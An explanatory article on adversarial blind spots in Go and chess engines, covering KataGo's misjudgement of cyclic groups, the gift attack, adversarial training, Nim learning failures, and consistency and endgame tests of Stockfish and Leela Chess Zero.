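In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), Lan, Zhang and colleagues looked for errors in four engines without playing games against them. They took positions from 99 recorded games and added one or two stones that should make no difference, usually deep inside one player's territory. In one example, Black can capture a large white group. With two useless stones added, KataGo at 50 visits saves four of its own stones instead of making the much bigger capture.

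The researchers used KataGo with 800 visits to check that the extra stones were harmless and the engine's new move was bad. KataGo could make the same mistake, so they also made it consider the move that had been best before the stones were added. Three amateur players then reviewed a random sample of 100 cases and quickly confirmed that the extra stones were meaningless in 90 per cent of them. They also recognised all the mistakes that networks had made without search, but only 70 per cent of those made with search.

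The table gives the results for the networks without search. A game counts if the researchers found at least one altered position where the engine's move lowered its chance of winning by 50 percentage points, or where its estimate of that chance was wrong by 50 points. The fourth engine, CGI, is also an AlphaZero-type program.

| Engine | Games with a bad move, % | Games with a bad estimate, % | Average network evaluations used to look for a bad estimate |
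|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 92 | 100 | 6,152 |
| Leela Zero | 97 | 98 | 37,533 |
| ELF OpenGo | 97 | 100 | 11,108 |
| CGI | 96 | 100 | 40 |

All four engines have such errors in nearly every game, but the errors are much easier to find in some engines than in others. CGI's evaluation failed after about 40 attempts, while Leela Zero's took almost a thousand times as many. Stronger engines did not always take more attempts, since KataGo's evaluation failed after fewer than Leela Zero's or ELF OpenGo's.

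Lan and colleagues tested the effect of search on KataGo alone, using 19 of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games. With 25 visits, they could still induce a bad move in every game. With 50 visits, they could do so in 68 per cent of games, and Wang estimates that KataGo is not yet superhuman at 50 visits. Wang and colleagues also object that the altered positions are unrealistic. The networks receive the most recent moves as part of their input, so an added stone looks like a pointless move that the engine has just chosen. An attacker who could force such moves would have easier ways to win.

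The move history seems to be part of the problem. Lan and colleagues noticed that the engines relied too heavily on the last move. When they averaged KataGo's policy over two orders of the same moves, the share of games in which a single added stone could induce a bad move fell from 84 to 58 per cent. Any engine that uses recent moves this way might have the same weakness, but the experiment can't confirm it. Lan and colleagues searched for each engine's errors separately and did not check whether a board that fooled KataGo also fooled Leela Zero, so the two engines could fail at similar rates but on different boards.

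## Why do separately trained Go engines share a weakness?

The most likely reason is that large rings rarely matter in ordinary games, so networks learn a way of judging groups that works almost everywhere else. Convolution may make the problem worse, but a transformer also misjudges rings. Self-play may keep networks from correcting the error, but a network that learned only from human games makes it too. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says people are still not entirely sure why networks make this mistake.

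The shared weakness must come mainly from how the networks learn, or from what their separate collections of games have in common. Go itself is a poor explanation, because people can learn to see the danger from a few examples. Shared training data doesn't explain it either, since KataGo and ELF OpenGo trained on separate games.

### Counting around a ring

Wu's explanation is based on how convolutional networks move information. In each layer, a point on the board receives information only from its immediate neighbours, so information about a long group has to travel along it step by step. In *Ars Technica article about go*, a forum thread, Wu suggests that networks learn something like a procedure that follows the group in every direction, counting eyes and liberties until the group ends. If the total is two eyes, or more liberties than the neighbouring groups have, the network would evaluate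 the group as safe.

In a line of 20 stones with three liberties, information about each liberty reaches a given stone from one side only, so the total at every stone is correct. If the line is bent into a closed ring that still has three liberties, information about each liberty can reach a stone from both sides. This makes the total about six, and it keeps rising with every lap because the ring has no end. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, don't cause this problem because they are very common and a few layers are enough to cover the whole shape.

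Wu suspects that the networks miscount eyes as well as liberties, and that the miscounting of eyes would be easier to study. A group with two or more eyes is alive whatever surrounds it, so a network that counts one eye twice will rate the group as almost certain to live. Many liberties are a weaker guarantee, because a group without eyes can still lose a capturing race against neighbouring groups that cannot die. A miscount of eyes would therefore fit KataGo's extreme confidence, which often lasts until just before the capture.

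Rings also break a rule of thumb that players use. An eye is usually false, meaning it does not help the group live, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. Both eyes of a shape called the two-headed dragon look false by this rule, but the group lives because its stones connect the long way round. Wu says in the thread that engines were already known to misjudge two-headed dragons before anyone trained an adversary. But a network that relied on the rule would evaluate a living group as dead, while the cyclic attack needs a network that evaluates a dying group as alive, so one wrong rule may not explain both errors.

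The best evidence for Wu's explanation comes from editing positions. Cutting the ring at a single point, while leaving the inner group completely surrounded, consistently removes KataGo's error. When a forum reader objected that KataGo can solve other problems in which a group surrounds enemy stones, Wu replied that this is why the closed ring must be what matters. The channels that Wang and colleagues found to react to a closed ring were also deep in the network, in layer 26, as one would expect if the signal first has to travel around the stones.

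Nobody has traced a running total from layer to layer, so this evidence does not show that the networks count anything twice. The explanation is that convolution makes the wrong method easy to learn, and large rings are so rare that training hardly ever penalises that method. Wu put the chance that this was broadly right at more than 70 per cent.

### A transformer with the same flaw

If the flaw required convolution, a network without convolution should judge rings correctly. Tseng and colleagues tested this with their transformer, which can combine information from any points on the board within a single layer. They trained it only on games it played against itself, so it could not have inherited the flaw from a convolutional engine's games.

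The network had 16 layers, and training it took the equivalent of 563 days on one V100 graphics processor. Tseng and colleagues estimate that, with 32,768 visits per move, it plays at the level of the best humans. They base this on matches against KataGo, games on a public server and three games against professionals, two of which it won.

The transformer had the flaw and misjudged rings even on boards as small as 11 by 11. The original adversary won 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits and, after further training, 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. A human expert could also carry out the attack.

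So the flaw doesn't require convolution. Convolution could still contribute to it, because a transformer doesn't have to use its long-range connections for this purpose. Passing counts from stone to stone may be the easiest method for any architecture to learn, as long as it gives the right answer in nearly every game. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would avoid the problem.

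The attack on the transformer also looked different, with small groups inside the ring and crowded boards. In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these experiments, a reader who had earlier blamed convolution conceded the point but wondered whether the original attack was still in some sense specific to convolutional networks. Wu advised against reading much into the difference. There are very many kinds of ring, and once an adversary finds one that wins, training gives it little push toward another.

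### Mixing convolution with attention

The best evidence that architecture still plays a part comes from *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2025), which compared two Go networks with ten blocks of layers each. One was purely convolutional. The other had three transformer blocks spaced out among seven convolutional ones.

They first tested whether the networks could predict who would end up owning the stones of a ring, using 24 games from Wang's project in which the adversary had trapped KataGo. The prediction for each point runs from −1 for White to 1 for Black, so a fully confident wrong prediction has a squared error of 4, and always predicting 0, or undecided, would give an error of 1. The convolutional network's error averaged 2.58 and the hybrid's 1.07.

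On average, then, the hybrid did no better than answering "undecided" every time, though its answers may have been a mixture of confident right and wrong ones. If every answer had been fully confident, the two scores would mean that the convolutional network was wrong about 65 per cent of the time and the hybrid about 27 per cent.

The second test fits that interpretation. Both networks played the original adversary from positions in the same 24 games, with the ring already on the board, and had to find the moves that would save it. The adversary beat the convolutional network in 70.44 per cent of games and the hybrid in 23.91 per cent.

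Ju and colleagues give margins of error of about three percentage points, based on 720 games. But those games came from 24 starting positions, each played 30 times, and games from the same position are likely to end alike. If they always did, the result would be equivalent to losing from about 17 of the 24 positions with one network and about six with the other. The improvement would still be big, but its size would be much less certain.

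More seriously, nobody trained a new adversary against the hybrid. The original adversary had adapted to KataGo, and it almost never beat Tseng's transformer until further training let it win most games. The hybrid's low rate of losses therefore doesn't show that it is safe. The ownership test is more informative because it doesn't depend on the attacker's skill, and it suggests that the hybrid does judge these particular rings better.

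The comparison also keeps the training games the same, so adding attention reduced the errors without any new examples of rings. Architecture therefore seems to affect how much a network learns from the few rings it sees. It is unclear why Tseng's pure transformer did not benefit in the same way. Ju and colleagues found that networks of mostly transformer blocks played worse than convolutional ones on the 9-by-9 board, and attribute this to weaker recognition of local patterns. A network may need to read local fights accurately before it can use a view of the whole ring.

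### Rare rings and self-play

With convolution excluded as the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely remaining candidate. A network that plays only against itself always faces an opponent of the same strength that evaluates positions the same way. If that opponent also evaluates a ring as safe, it has no reason to surround it. The capture then never happens, so the games contain no evidence against the error.

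Self-play doesn't seem to be necessary for the flaw either, which complicates this argument. To save compute, Ju and colleagues trained both of their 19-by-19 networks on a million games by strong human players from the Go server Tygem, with no self-play. The convolutional network still lost most of its games from the cyclic positions. It may have lost some of them because it was a weaker player than the full KataGo, but the hybrid network learned from the same games and lost far fewer.

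Large rings are rare in both human games and self-play games. Wu estimates that a large ring whose survival is in doubt arises naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and often makes the news. Even when one arises, the wrong method may give the right answer, because many rings have enough eyes or liberties to live.

Training can include many rings even though they are rare. KataGo's main training run has produced more than 106 million games, so even if only one in 10,000 contained a ring, the network would get over 10,000 examples, far more than any person studies. But training reduces the average error over all positions, and a method that handles rings correctly would take up part of the network's capacity while barely improving that average.

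Self-play may still be part of why the flaw persists. A network trained on a fixed collection of human games can learn only from the rings in those games, whereas a self-play engine keeps generating new games and could in principle discover that rings are worth attacking. Tseng and colleagues suggest training methods that might lead to this discovery, such as having a population of different strategies play one another, or using methods like that of the Stratego program DeepNash, which aims directly for a strategy nobody can exploit. If a Go engine trained in this way learned to defend its rings without being shown any, that would be good evidence that ordinary self-play is at fault. Nobody seems to have tried this with an engine of KataGo's strength.

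### What examples taught KataGo

If scarcity is the cause, adding examples should help, and it does up to a point. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of self-play games from hand-made positions based on the cyclic attack. As players found other kinds of ring, the developers added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent. This training stopped the original adversary, and Wu says in the interview that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong.

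This is strong evidence that a convolutional network can represent the right answer for most rings. But it doesn't learn the general idea. Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries against KataGo's networks from December 2023 and May 2024, and found that both were still vulnerable.

Their nine-round arms race was a more thorough defence. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. It usually learned to win more than 95 per cent of its games against that adversary, but seldom all of them, even though the adversary was a very poor player. The table gives the results of the most successful new attacks and includes the transformer for comparison.

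| Engine under attack | New attack | Engine's visits per move | Adversary's wins, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, by the ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81 |
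| KataGo after nine rounds | The same | 4,096 | 4 |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78 |

The separately trained adversary is the fairest test of the nine rounds, because KataGo had never played it or its predecessors. It started from an early version of the original adversary that did not yet use rings, and it still learned a cyclic attack. When KataGo used 256 visits, the new adversary needed less training to win most of its games than the original had needed to beat the undefended KataGo. The defence worked much better with more search. At 4,096 visits, the adversary's win rate stalled at 4 per cent during training. The nine rounds seem to have left KataGo's network vulnerable to the attack but made its search more likely to detect it in time.

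Even a small change in the size of the ring or in the stones inside it can bring back KataGo's old mistake. According to Wu, this happens because ring positions vary in too many ways for a network's training to cover them all. For example, the ring may have a large eye, a small eye or none, and the group inside it may be dead, alive or unsettled. The ring may also be in a capturing race with another group, or a ko may be going on. Eight such features with only three possibilities each would give 3⁸, or 6,561, combinations.

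Ordinary capturing races vary just as much, but self-play produces so many of them that the network learns to handle most kinds. Little of that skill seems to carry over to rings. The scarcity of rings in self-play therefore explains only part of the weakness. These networks also need many examples of each kind of position, whereas a person can learn from a few examples of one kind and apply the lesson to others.

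Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might still remove the weakness. In their experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them, so a way to generate varied attacks with less compute would help most.

### KataGo moves to transformers

The main KataGo run has since changed its architecture. On 29 July 2026, the KataGo project released version 1.17.0, the first official version to support transformers, and described the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. The first transformers joined the main run on 25 August, and its strongest network is now a transformer. In September, the project said that training problems were probably still limiting the transformers.

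The announcements do not mention rings, and nobody seems to have published a test of these networks on cyclic positions. Such a test would be more informative than the one on Tseng's transformer, because the new networks are much stronger and can learn from a run that has included games with rings since 2022. If a newly trained adversary beat them as well, better architecture and added examples together would not have removed the flaw. If the adversary failed, researchers would have to compare the transformers with convolutional networks trained on the same games to find out which change had helped.

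### The gift attack

The gift attack, one of the new attacks on KataGo, does not use rings. KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two. It plays as if it could then take one stone back, which is normally allowed, but here the superko rule forbids the recapture because it would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. The adversary arranges the position so that the exchange brings one of its dead groups back to life.

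*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, reports that the attack won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network playing with 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues estimate that this network is superhuman with 64 or more visits. Training the adversary took 6 per cent as much compute as training KataGo. The gift is a strange blunder, because KataGo trained with superko rules and its network receives an input that marks the moves they forbid. KataGo would have gained nothing from the exchange even if the recapture had been legal.

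The reader who had blamed convolution suggested that the new attacks might work by delaying the damage until it is too many moves ahead for the network to predict. Wu replied that this does not fit the gift attack, in which the policy and the value both fail to account for something only two or three moves away. Because the error is so few moves away, search also corrects it more easily than it corrects errors about a ring.

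Wu found that switching the superko rule on or off did not change the network's outputs. The same shape appears fairly often in normal games, usually after a different order of moves that makes it harmless. The type of superko rule also affects the right move in only a tiny fraction of positions. Wu's best guess is that the network learned to treat the shape as harmless everywhere.

The gift attack makes convolution a less likely root cause of KataGo's blind spots, because nothing about the attack requires a view of the whole board. Much as with the rings, KataGo learned something that is nearly always true, and the adversary found the exception. The published results cover only KataGo, so they do not show whether other engines have the same weakness.

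### Other patterns that engines misread

Several other weaknesses have appeared in more than one Go engine. The best known is misreading ladders, zigzag chases that can run across the whole board. ELF OpenGo's handling of ladders kept fluctuating during training, and Wu gave KataGo the outcome of some simple capturing sequences as an input instead of relying on the network to compute them.

Ju and colleagues also tested their two networks on ladders. They collected about 1.7 million ladders from the human games, half ending in escape and half in capture. Probes of the networks' activations predicted the outcome correctly 59 per cent of the time for the convolutional network and 80 per cent for the hybrid.

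Ladders are much more common than large rings, so rarity is a less convincing explanation for networks' trouble with them. The hybrid's advantage suggests that convolutional networks have difficulty carrying information a long way across the board. That supports the first part of Wu's explanation for rings more directly than the ring experiments do, though a network can at least partly overcome the difficulty with ladders because it has so many to learn from.

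Leela Zero also has trouble counting liberties. Users found positions in which it fails to detect that a large group has only one liberty left. Wu thinks that the networks accumulate rules of thumb, which together work almost always but leave many small gaps. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of how Leela Zero reads ladders, started instead from the natural expectation that a strong network should have a concept of liberties that works for groups of any size and shape. Strong players estimate how many moves the opponent would need rather than simply counting empty points, because some liberties take extra preparation to fill. So even a network that handles fights well might not contain a plain liberty count for a probe to find.

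The flying dagger is a long and complicated opening sequence in one corner, named after the Chinese professional Mi Yuting. According to Wang's team, it used to be a widespread weakness among engines, but developers have since made targeted fixes, so playing it no longer wins consistently against top engines such as KataGo.

An early eighteenth-century Japanese problem, number 120 in the collection *Igo Hatsuyōron*, contains an even rarer shape. A string of more than a dozen stones has only one liberty left, but the opponent can't capture it immediately without losing a larger race. Wu says in the interview that engines trained for normal play are basically hopeless at this problem, because such a group can nearly always be captured.

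Wu then trained a version of KataGo whose games all started from the problem. After about half a week, it began to find good moves that earlier analyses had missed, and volunteers later extended the work. The same kind of network, trained by the same self-play method, had learned the shape once it was no longer rare. This is perhaps the clearest evidence that scarcity is the cause, although the network had only one starting position to master, whereas rings come in thousands of kinds.

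### Games that defeat the recipe

AlphaZero's method can also fail when the pattern it needs is in every position. In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The winning strategy, known since 1901, uses the nim-sum, which is the total of the heap sizes when they are written in binary and added without carrying. If the nim-sum is zero, the player to move will lose against correct play.

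Heaps of 3, 5 and 6 are 011, 101 and 110 in binary. Each column contains two ones, so the nim-sum is zero and the player to move loses against good play. With heaps of 3, 5 and 7, the last column has three ones. The player to move can win by taking one counter from the heap of 7, which makes the nim-sum zero.

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim and found that it learned well on small boards but got much worse as they added heaps. It could not master games with ten heaps, though they would have expected the method to handle more than 50. On large boards, the policy and the value were no better than random guesses, so they could not guide the search.

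A proposed explanation for why self-play struggles with Nim is parity, or whether a number of ones is odd or even. Covering a small part of a Go board still leaves a good idea of who is ahead, but covering one heap in Nim may leave no information about who is winning. A network therefore gains nothing from being partly right, and its early, nearly random games are too noisy for it to learn the exact rule. Self-play needs a slightly better network to produce slightly better games, and in Nim that first improvement may never happen.

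A neural network can represent the rule. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a network whose weights were constructed directly instead of trained. It plays Nim with three heaps of up to seven counters and never loses from the 448 winning positions. The difficulty in Zhou and Riis's experiments is learning the rule from self-play.

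The difficulty also depends on the network's input. *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (2024) shows that including a short history of moves can make the calculation local. Suppose the heaps were 3, 5 and 6, with a nim-sum of zero, and the opponent has just reduced the 6 to 4. The new nim-sum depends only on the heap that changed. In binary, 6 is 110 and 4 is 100, which differ only in the middle digit, so the new nim-sum is 010. When the input shows that the previous nim-sum was zero, the network can calculate the new one without using the other heaps.

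This shortcut may not carry over to other games. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, tried it on Chomp, in which players take turns biting off a corner of a rectangular grid and the player left with the poisoned square loses. They compared the program's moves with those of a perfect solver over 60 games on each board. On a 9-by-10 grid, the standard program chose a best move 61 per cent of the time when one existed, and its first move was wrong in every game. Giving the program previous positions as well lowered its rate of best moves to 48 per cent.

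The standard program made no mistakes in winning positions on the square boards tested. On a square board, the first player can win by following a simple rule of leaving two arms of equal length and then copying the opponent's moves. No such rule is known for most rectangles.

When Kong and colleagues added the solver's answers to the training, the program chose a best move 95 per cent of the time on the 9-by-10 grid and every time on the 10-by-11. In Connect Four, adding the solver's answers raised the rate only from 79 to 85 per cent, and all 60 games still contained mistakes. The networks could evidently learn much better strategies than they had learned through self-play.

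Engines fail to learn Nim because no rough rule is good enough to start the learning, whereas they misjudge cyclic groups in Go because their rough rule for judging groups works so well that training almost never gives them reason to replace it. In both cases, a second team that uses the same training method can expect the same failure, even if it shares no code or games with the first.

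## Do chess engines share weaknesses too?

Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero share some weaknesses, but the documented ones are much milder than the flaw behind the cyclic attack. Nobody seems to have published a strategy that lets a weak player regularly beat either engine at full strength. Researchers have found individual positions that the engines misjudge. Both engines sometimes give different scores to equivalent positions, and their networks have trouble with some of the same endings. Stockfish seems worse than Leela at recognising fortresses, while Leela seems worse at finding certain forced mates.

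### No published attack

The lack of a published attack is only weak evidence that none exists, because few people seem to have looked for one. In a forum discussion that xutw21 started, a commenter who appears to be one of the researchers behind the attack on KataGo wrote that they planned to try a similar attack on Leela Chess Zero, but the team's follow-up paper was again about Go. Training the cyclic adversary took a lot of computing time, and nobody has reported a comparable effort in chess. Anyone who tried and failed may not have published the result.

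The closest work is *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025), which includes a set of puzzles, generated with reinforcement learning, that it calls adversarial to chess engines. Stockfish often needs a long search to find the best line in them, probably because the boards are crowded and the search tree is large. This doesn't give an opponent a winning strategy, because they would still have to reach such a position in a game, and a long enough search can still find the best line.

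### Why chess may be harder to attack

The cyclic attack succeeds because KataGo's search doesn't reach the capture in time, even when the capture is only about eight moves away. Looking that far ahead is much easier in chess. With ideal move ordering, alpha-beta search examines roughly the square root of the number of possible lines. For eight half-moves with 30 legal moves at each turn, that is 30⁴, or 810,000 positions, which Stockfish could score in about a sixtieth of a second at 50 million positions per second. With 250 legal moves, a typical number in Go, it would be 250⁴, or 3.9 billion positions, and a network like KataGo's takes far longer to score each position.

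A chessboard is also only eight squares wide, so even a convolutional network needs few layers to relate any two squares. Players capture chess pieces one at a time, so a chess network never has to count liberties along a chain of 50 stones, as a Go network might.

Draws probably also protect chess engines. In chess, a misjudgement loses the game only if it is big enough to turn a draw into a loss, whereas Go with a half-point komi has no draws. A chess player who opened as badly as the cyclic adversary does would also probably be checkmated long before any trap could work.

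Nobody has tested these explanations, and they fit Stockfish better than Leela. Leela examines far fewer positions and spends most of its search on moves its policy already favours. An attacker would probably do best to start with Leela at a low number of visits.

### One position, two scores

A superhuman engine's errors are hard to detect when no stronger player can check for them. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, avoid this problem by giving an engine two positions that must have the same value and comparing its scores. If the scores differ widely, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

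They used four checks:

- Mirroring swaps the two sides, so that White gets Black's position and the other way round.
- A forced move is the only legal one, so playing it cannot change the value of the position.
- A recommended move is the engine's own choice, so playing it should change the score very little.
- Rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference if there are no pawns and neither side can castle.

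For the first three checks, Fluri and colleagues took 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games. For the last, they generated 200,000 random positions with eight pieces, applied seven rotations and reflections to each, and recorded the largest difference. An engine therefore had more chances to fail this check than the others. They gave Leela 400 visits per position and played at least 1,000 games between Leela and Stockfish 15.1 to match their strength. Stockfish needed about 81,000 positions per move to match Leela.

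The table gives the share of positions where the two scores differed by more than 0.05 or 0.5, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win).

| Check | Leela, over 0.05 | Leela, over 0.5 | Stockfish, over 0.05 | Stockfish, over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | 0.4% | Below 0.01% | 25.0% | 0.9% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.01% | 11.1% | 0.8% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.03% | 25.6% | 1.1% |
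| Rotation or reflection | 20.2% | 0.09% | 7.5% | 1.8% |

Stockfish looks less consistent than Leela on most checks, but Fluri and colleagues warn against comparing their figures directly. Stockfish's scores had to be converted to Leela's scale, and Stockfish may report a certain win where Leela would first have to find a forced checkmate. This exaggerates the differences between Stockfish's scores.

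Comparing the checks within each engine is safer. Leela failed the mirroring check about 50 times less often than the recommended-move check, while Stockfish failed both about equally often. Leela probably does better on mirroring because its network always receives the board from the viewpoint of the player to move, so a mirrored position gives it almost the same input.

Some of these failures are real blunders. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended moving a rook to e8 and estimated Black's chance of winning at 68 per cent. After that move, its estimate fell to zero because White could then checkmate.

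More search helps, but slowly. The next table shows how often Leela's score changed after its recommended move.

| Visits | Changed by more than 0.05 | Changed by more than 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 11.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 0.2% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.03% |

Search seems to matter for Stockfish as well. Version 15.1 still included the old handwritten evaluation, with which Stockfish had to search about 4.1 million positions per move to match Leela. With that much search, the handwritten version was more consistent than the neural version on most checks, but the advantage disappeared when Fluri and colleagues cut its search to 81,000 positions. The share of rotated boards with a difference above 0.25 rose from 1.2 to 12.4 per cent, compared with 3.6 per cent for the neural version.

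They also used a genetic algorithm to look for Leela's failures, repeatedly combining and altering the positions that produced the largest differences. At 1,600 visits, the difference exceeded 0.75 in 0.01 per cent of random positions, compared with 0.08 to 0.2 per cent in three runs of the algorithm. Like the altered Go boards that Lan and colleagues studied, these positions reveal errors without showing how an opponent could bring them about.

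### What causes Stockfish's inconsistency?

Software researchers call such checks metamorphic tests. They change a program's input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, so testers don't need to know the correct output. Méndez and colleagues (2023) reported many failures in Stockfish 15. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues repeated the study in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025).

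The original study had Stockfish search only ten half-moves deep, and many of its positions were random, endgames or checkmate problems. Martin and colleagues got similar results under these conditions. A pair of positions failed only if the difference between their scores exceeded both an absolute and a relative limit. The failure rate for mirrored positions was 31 per cent with an absolute limit of 0.1 pawns, and 10 per cent with a limit of one pawn and a looser relative limit.

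Searching deeper did not help on the original positions, where the failure rate for mirroring was on average about 7 percentage points higher at depths of 15 and 20. Failures were much rarer when the researchers combined a depth of 20 with positions from real games. They compared 21,000 positions from the chess site Lichess with their reflections, and only 3.4 per cent failed, averaged over all the limits they tried. Almost none failed once the absolute limit was above 0.3 pawns. Stockfish 16 failed slightly less often than Stockfish 15.

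One of the positions comes from a game by Magnus Carlsen. At a depth of 20, Stockfish 15 put White ahead by 0.66 pawns. In the mirrored position, it should have put Black ahead by the same amount, but it put Black ahead by 2.17. The two scores were also far apart at a depth of 6, close from 12 to 19, and close again from 25 onward. Martin and colleagues let the search run for up to 15 minutes on a sample of 200 realistic positions and found that the differences always disappeared.

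They traced most of the differences to the order in which Stockfish lists the legal moves. Mirroring changes this order, and Stockfish searches later moves less deeply, so it may examine a good move thoroughly in one position and only briefly in its mirror image. When they modified the program to list moves in the corresponding order in both positions, most of the differences vanished. They therefore consider the inconsistency a normal feature of the search, not a bug.

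This makes Stockfish's inconsistency look more like noise than a blind spot. KataGo's misjudgement of rings, by contrast, persisted in some positions even after a billion visits. Leela fails the same kind of test as Stockfish, but the cause must be partly different, since Leela's search does not work through a list of moves in this way. Its network was not built to treat a rotated board as the same position, and few of its training positions are pawnless, so it has probably learned the symmetry only approximately.

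### Endings with a known result

Endgame tablebases offer a stricter test, because they show which moves are wrong. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used them to check Leela's moves in endings with three or four pieces, counting the kings. They included only positions where the choice of move could change the result, and counted a move as a mistake if it worsened the result, but not if it only delayed a win.

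One study tested a strong convolutional network from 2021 and a very early network from the same training run. With 400 visits, the strong network made no mistakes in three-piece endings. The table combines results from six four-piece endings, covering about 20.6 million positions.

| Network | Mistakes with policy alone | Mistakes with 400 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

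The strong network with search therefore made about one mistake in 29,000 positions. Its policy did worst in drawn positions with a queen against a rook, where it chose a losing move 2 per cent of the time. Such draws are rare, because the queen nearly always wins this ending. Haque and colleagues also grouped the positions by the number of moves to checkmate, and found that the policy made more mistakes in groups with few positions. This resembles KataGo's trouble with rare shapes, though they did not check how often each kind of position had occurred in Leela's training games.

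Search occasionally made Leela's choice worse. In one position, the policy rated a winning pawn move slightly above a king move that only draws. But the value network scored the position after the king move higher, and the search chose the king move with up to 1,600 visits. From about 2,700 visits, it found the win and switched back to the pawn move. In another position, the policy and the search both chose a drawing move, and Leela needed about 12,000 visits to find a win.

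Sadmine and colleagues ran both engines on the same positions, so their study is the best available evidence of which errors each engine makes. They compared Leela's policy with the moves Stockfish 15.1 chose from its network alone, in endings with three to five pieces. The table gives the overall mistake rates and some of the endings where the engines were notably alike or different.

| Ending and correct result | Stockfish | Leela |
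|---|---|---|
| Queen against rook, draw | 9.6% | 4.6% |
| Bishop and knight against pawn, draw | 7.5% | 3.55% |
| Rook against rook, win | 1.63% | 0.23% |
| Queen and bishop against pawn, win | 0.40% | 1.14% |
| Queen and rook against pawn, draw | 0.54% | 3.44% |
| All wins | 1.47% | 1.32% |
| All draws | 1.67% | 1.07% |

Both engines had their highest mistake rates in the same two kinds of position, shown in the first two rows, but their rates differed a great deal elsewhere. Stockfish was seven times as likely as Leela to miss a win with rook against rook, while Leela was six times as likely as Stockfish to spoil a draw with queen and rook against pawn.

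In won positions with a queen and a rook against a pawn, Stockfish also made mistakes where human players would usually just take the pawn. The pawn was under attack in 87 per cent of the positions where Stockfish made a mistake, compared with 57.5 per cent of those where it moved correctly. For Leela, the figures were 51 and 58 per cent. Stockfish's network may be bad at judging such positions because the search normally plays out captures before the network scores the position, so the network doesn't need to be good at it.

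The study has two weaknesses. Sadmine and colleagues set Stockfish to a rating of 2850, the highest its limited-strength option allows. That option makes Stockfish deliberately choose inferior moves, so if it was active, some of the mistakes were artificial. Sadmine and colleagues also let both engines search 400 positions in four sets of endings. Both improved greatly, and Leela stayed ahead. But Fluri and colleagues found that Stockfish needs to search about 200 times as many positions as Leela to play equally well, so this test heavily favoured Leela.

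### Fortresses

A fortress is a position in which a player cannot lose despite being far behind in material. Suppose White has a king, a light-squared bishop and a pawn on the h-file, and Black has only a king, on h8. White is about four pawns ahead but can't win. The pawn would have to promote on h8, which is a dark square, so the bishop can never drive the king away from it. If White takes away all the squares around the king, Black has no legal move, and the game is a draw by stalemate.

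Here, searching deeper doesn't help an engine that relies on material, because White is still four pawns ahead at the end of almost every line. The search would have to reach a draw by rule, such as the one a player can claim after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. That is 100 half-moves away, and in a bigger fortress the stronger side can postpone it by moving a pawn. Tablebases solve the small example, but not fortresses with many pieces.

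Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, describe a computer tournament game in which Leela had a lost position against Stockfish but built a fortress and drew. At one point, only moving the king to g7 held the draw. The researchers' largest network, a transformer with 243 million parameters, gave this move a probability of 92.8 per cent without any search. It put the chance of a draw at 76 per cent and the chance of losing at 21.5 per cent.

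Stockfish gave its own side a seven-pawn lead in the same position, even after searching 11 billion positions. Its score stayed above three pawns for more than 100 moves, and Monroe and Chalmers say a three-pawn lead corresponds to a winning chance of over 99 per cent.

In another tournament game, Leela advanced a pawn to b4, trapping Stockfish's rook on b3, and won. Stockfish searched hundreds of millions of positions but did not rate its own position as unfavourable until several moves after the pawn advance. Monroe and Chalmers then removed White's pawn on b2, which made the trap impossible. Their network's probability for the pawn move fell from 37 to 5 per cent, and it rated Black's position as less promising, even though White had one pawn fewer. The network was therefore responding to the trap as well as to material.

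These examples show that Stockfish can misjudge such positions badly, but not how often it does. Monroe and Chalmers trained the networks that Leela used in both games, and they chose positions that showed those networks at their best. Stockfish does not fail on every fortress. *Diversifying AI* (2023) tested it on a set of drawn positions and found that it evaluated some correctly and misjudged others, perhaps because its score becomes inaccurate once one side's material advantage is large enough.

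Current versions of Stockfish may do better. The newest is Stockfish 18, rated 3692, according to *PAWN* (2026). Nobody seems to have published its evaluation of the tournament fortress, and Monroe and Chalmers do not name the version that got it wrong. Later versions have corrected some older errors. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) tested versions up to Stockfish 14 on two positions that Stockfish 8 had misjudged in its match against AlphaZero, and found a remarkable improvement with the switch to NNUE in version 12.

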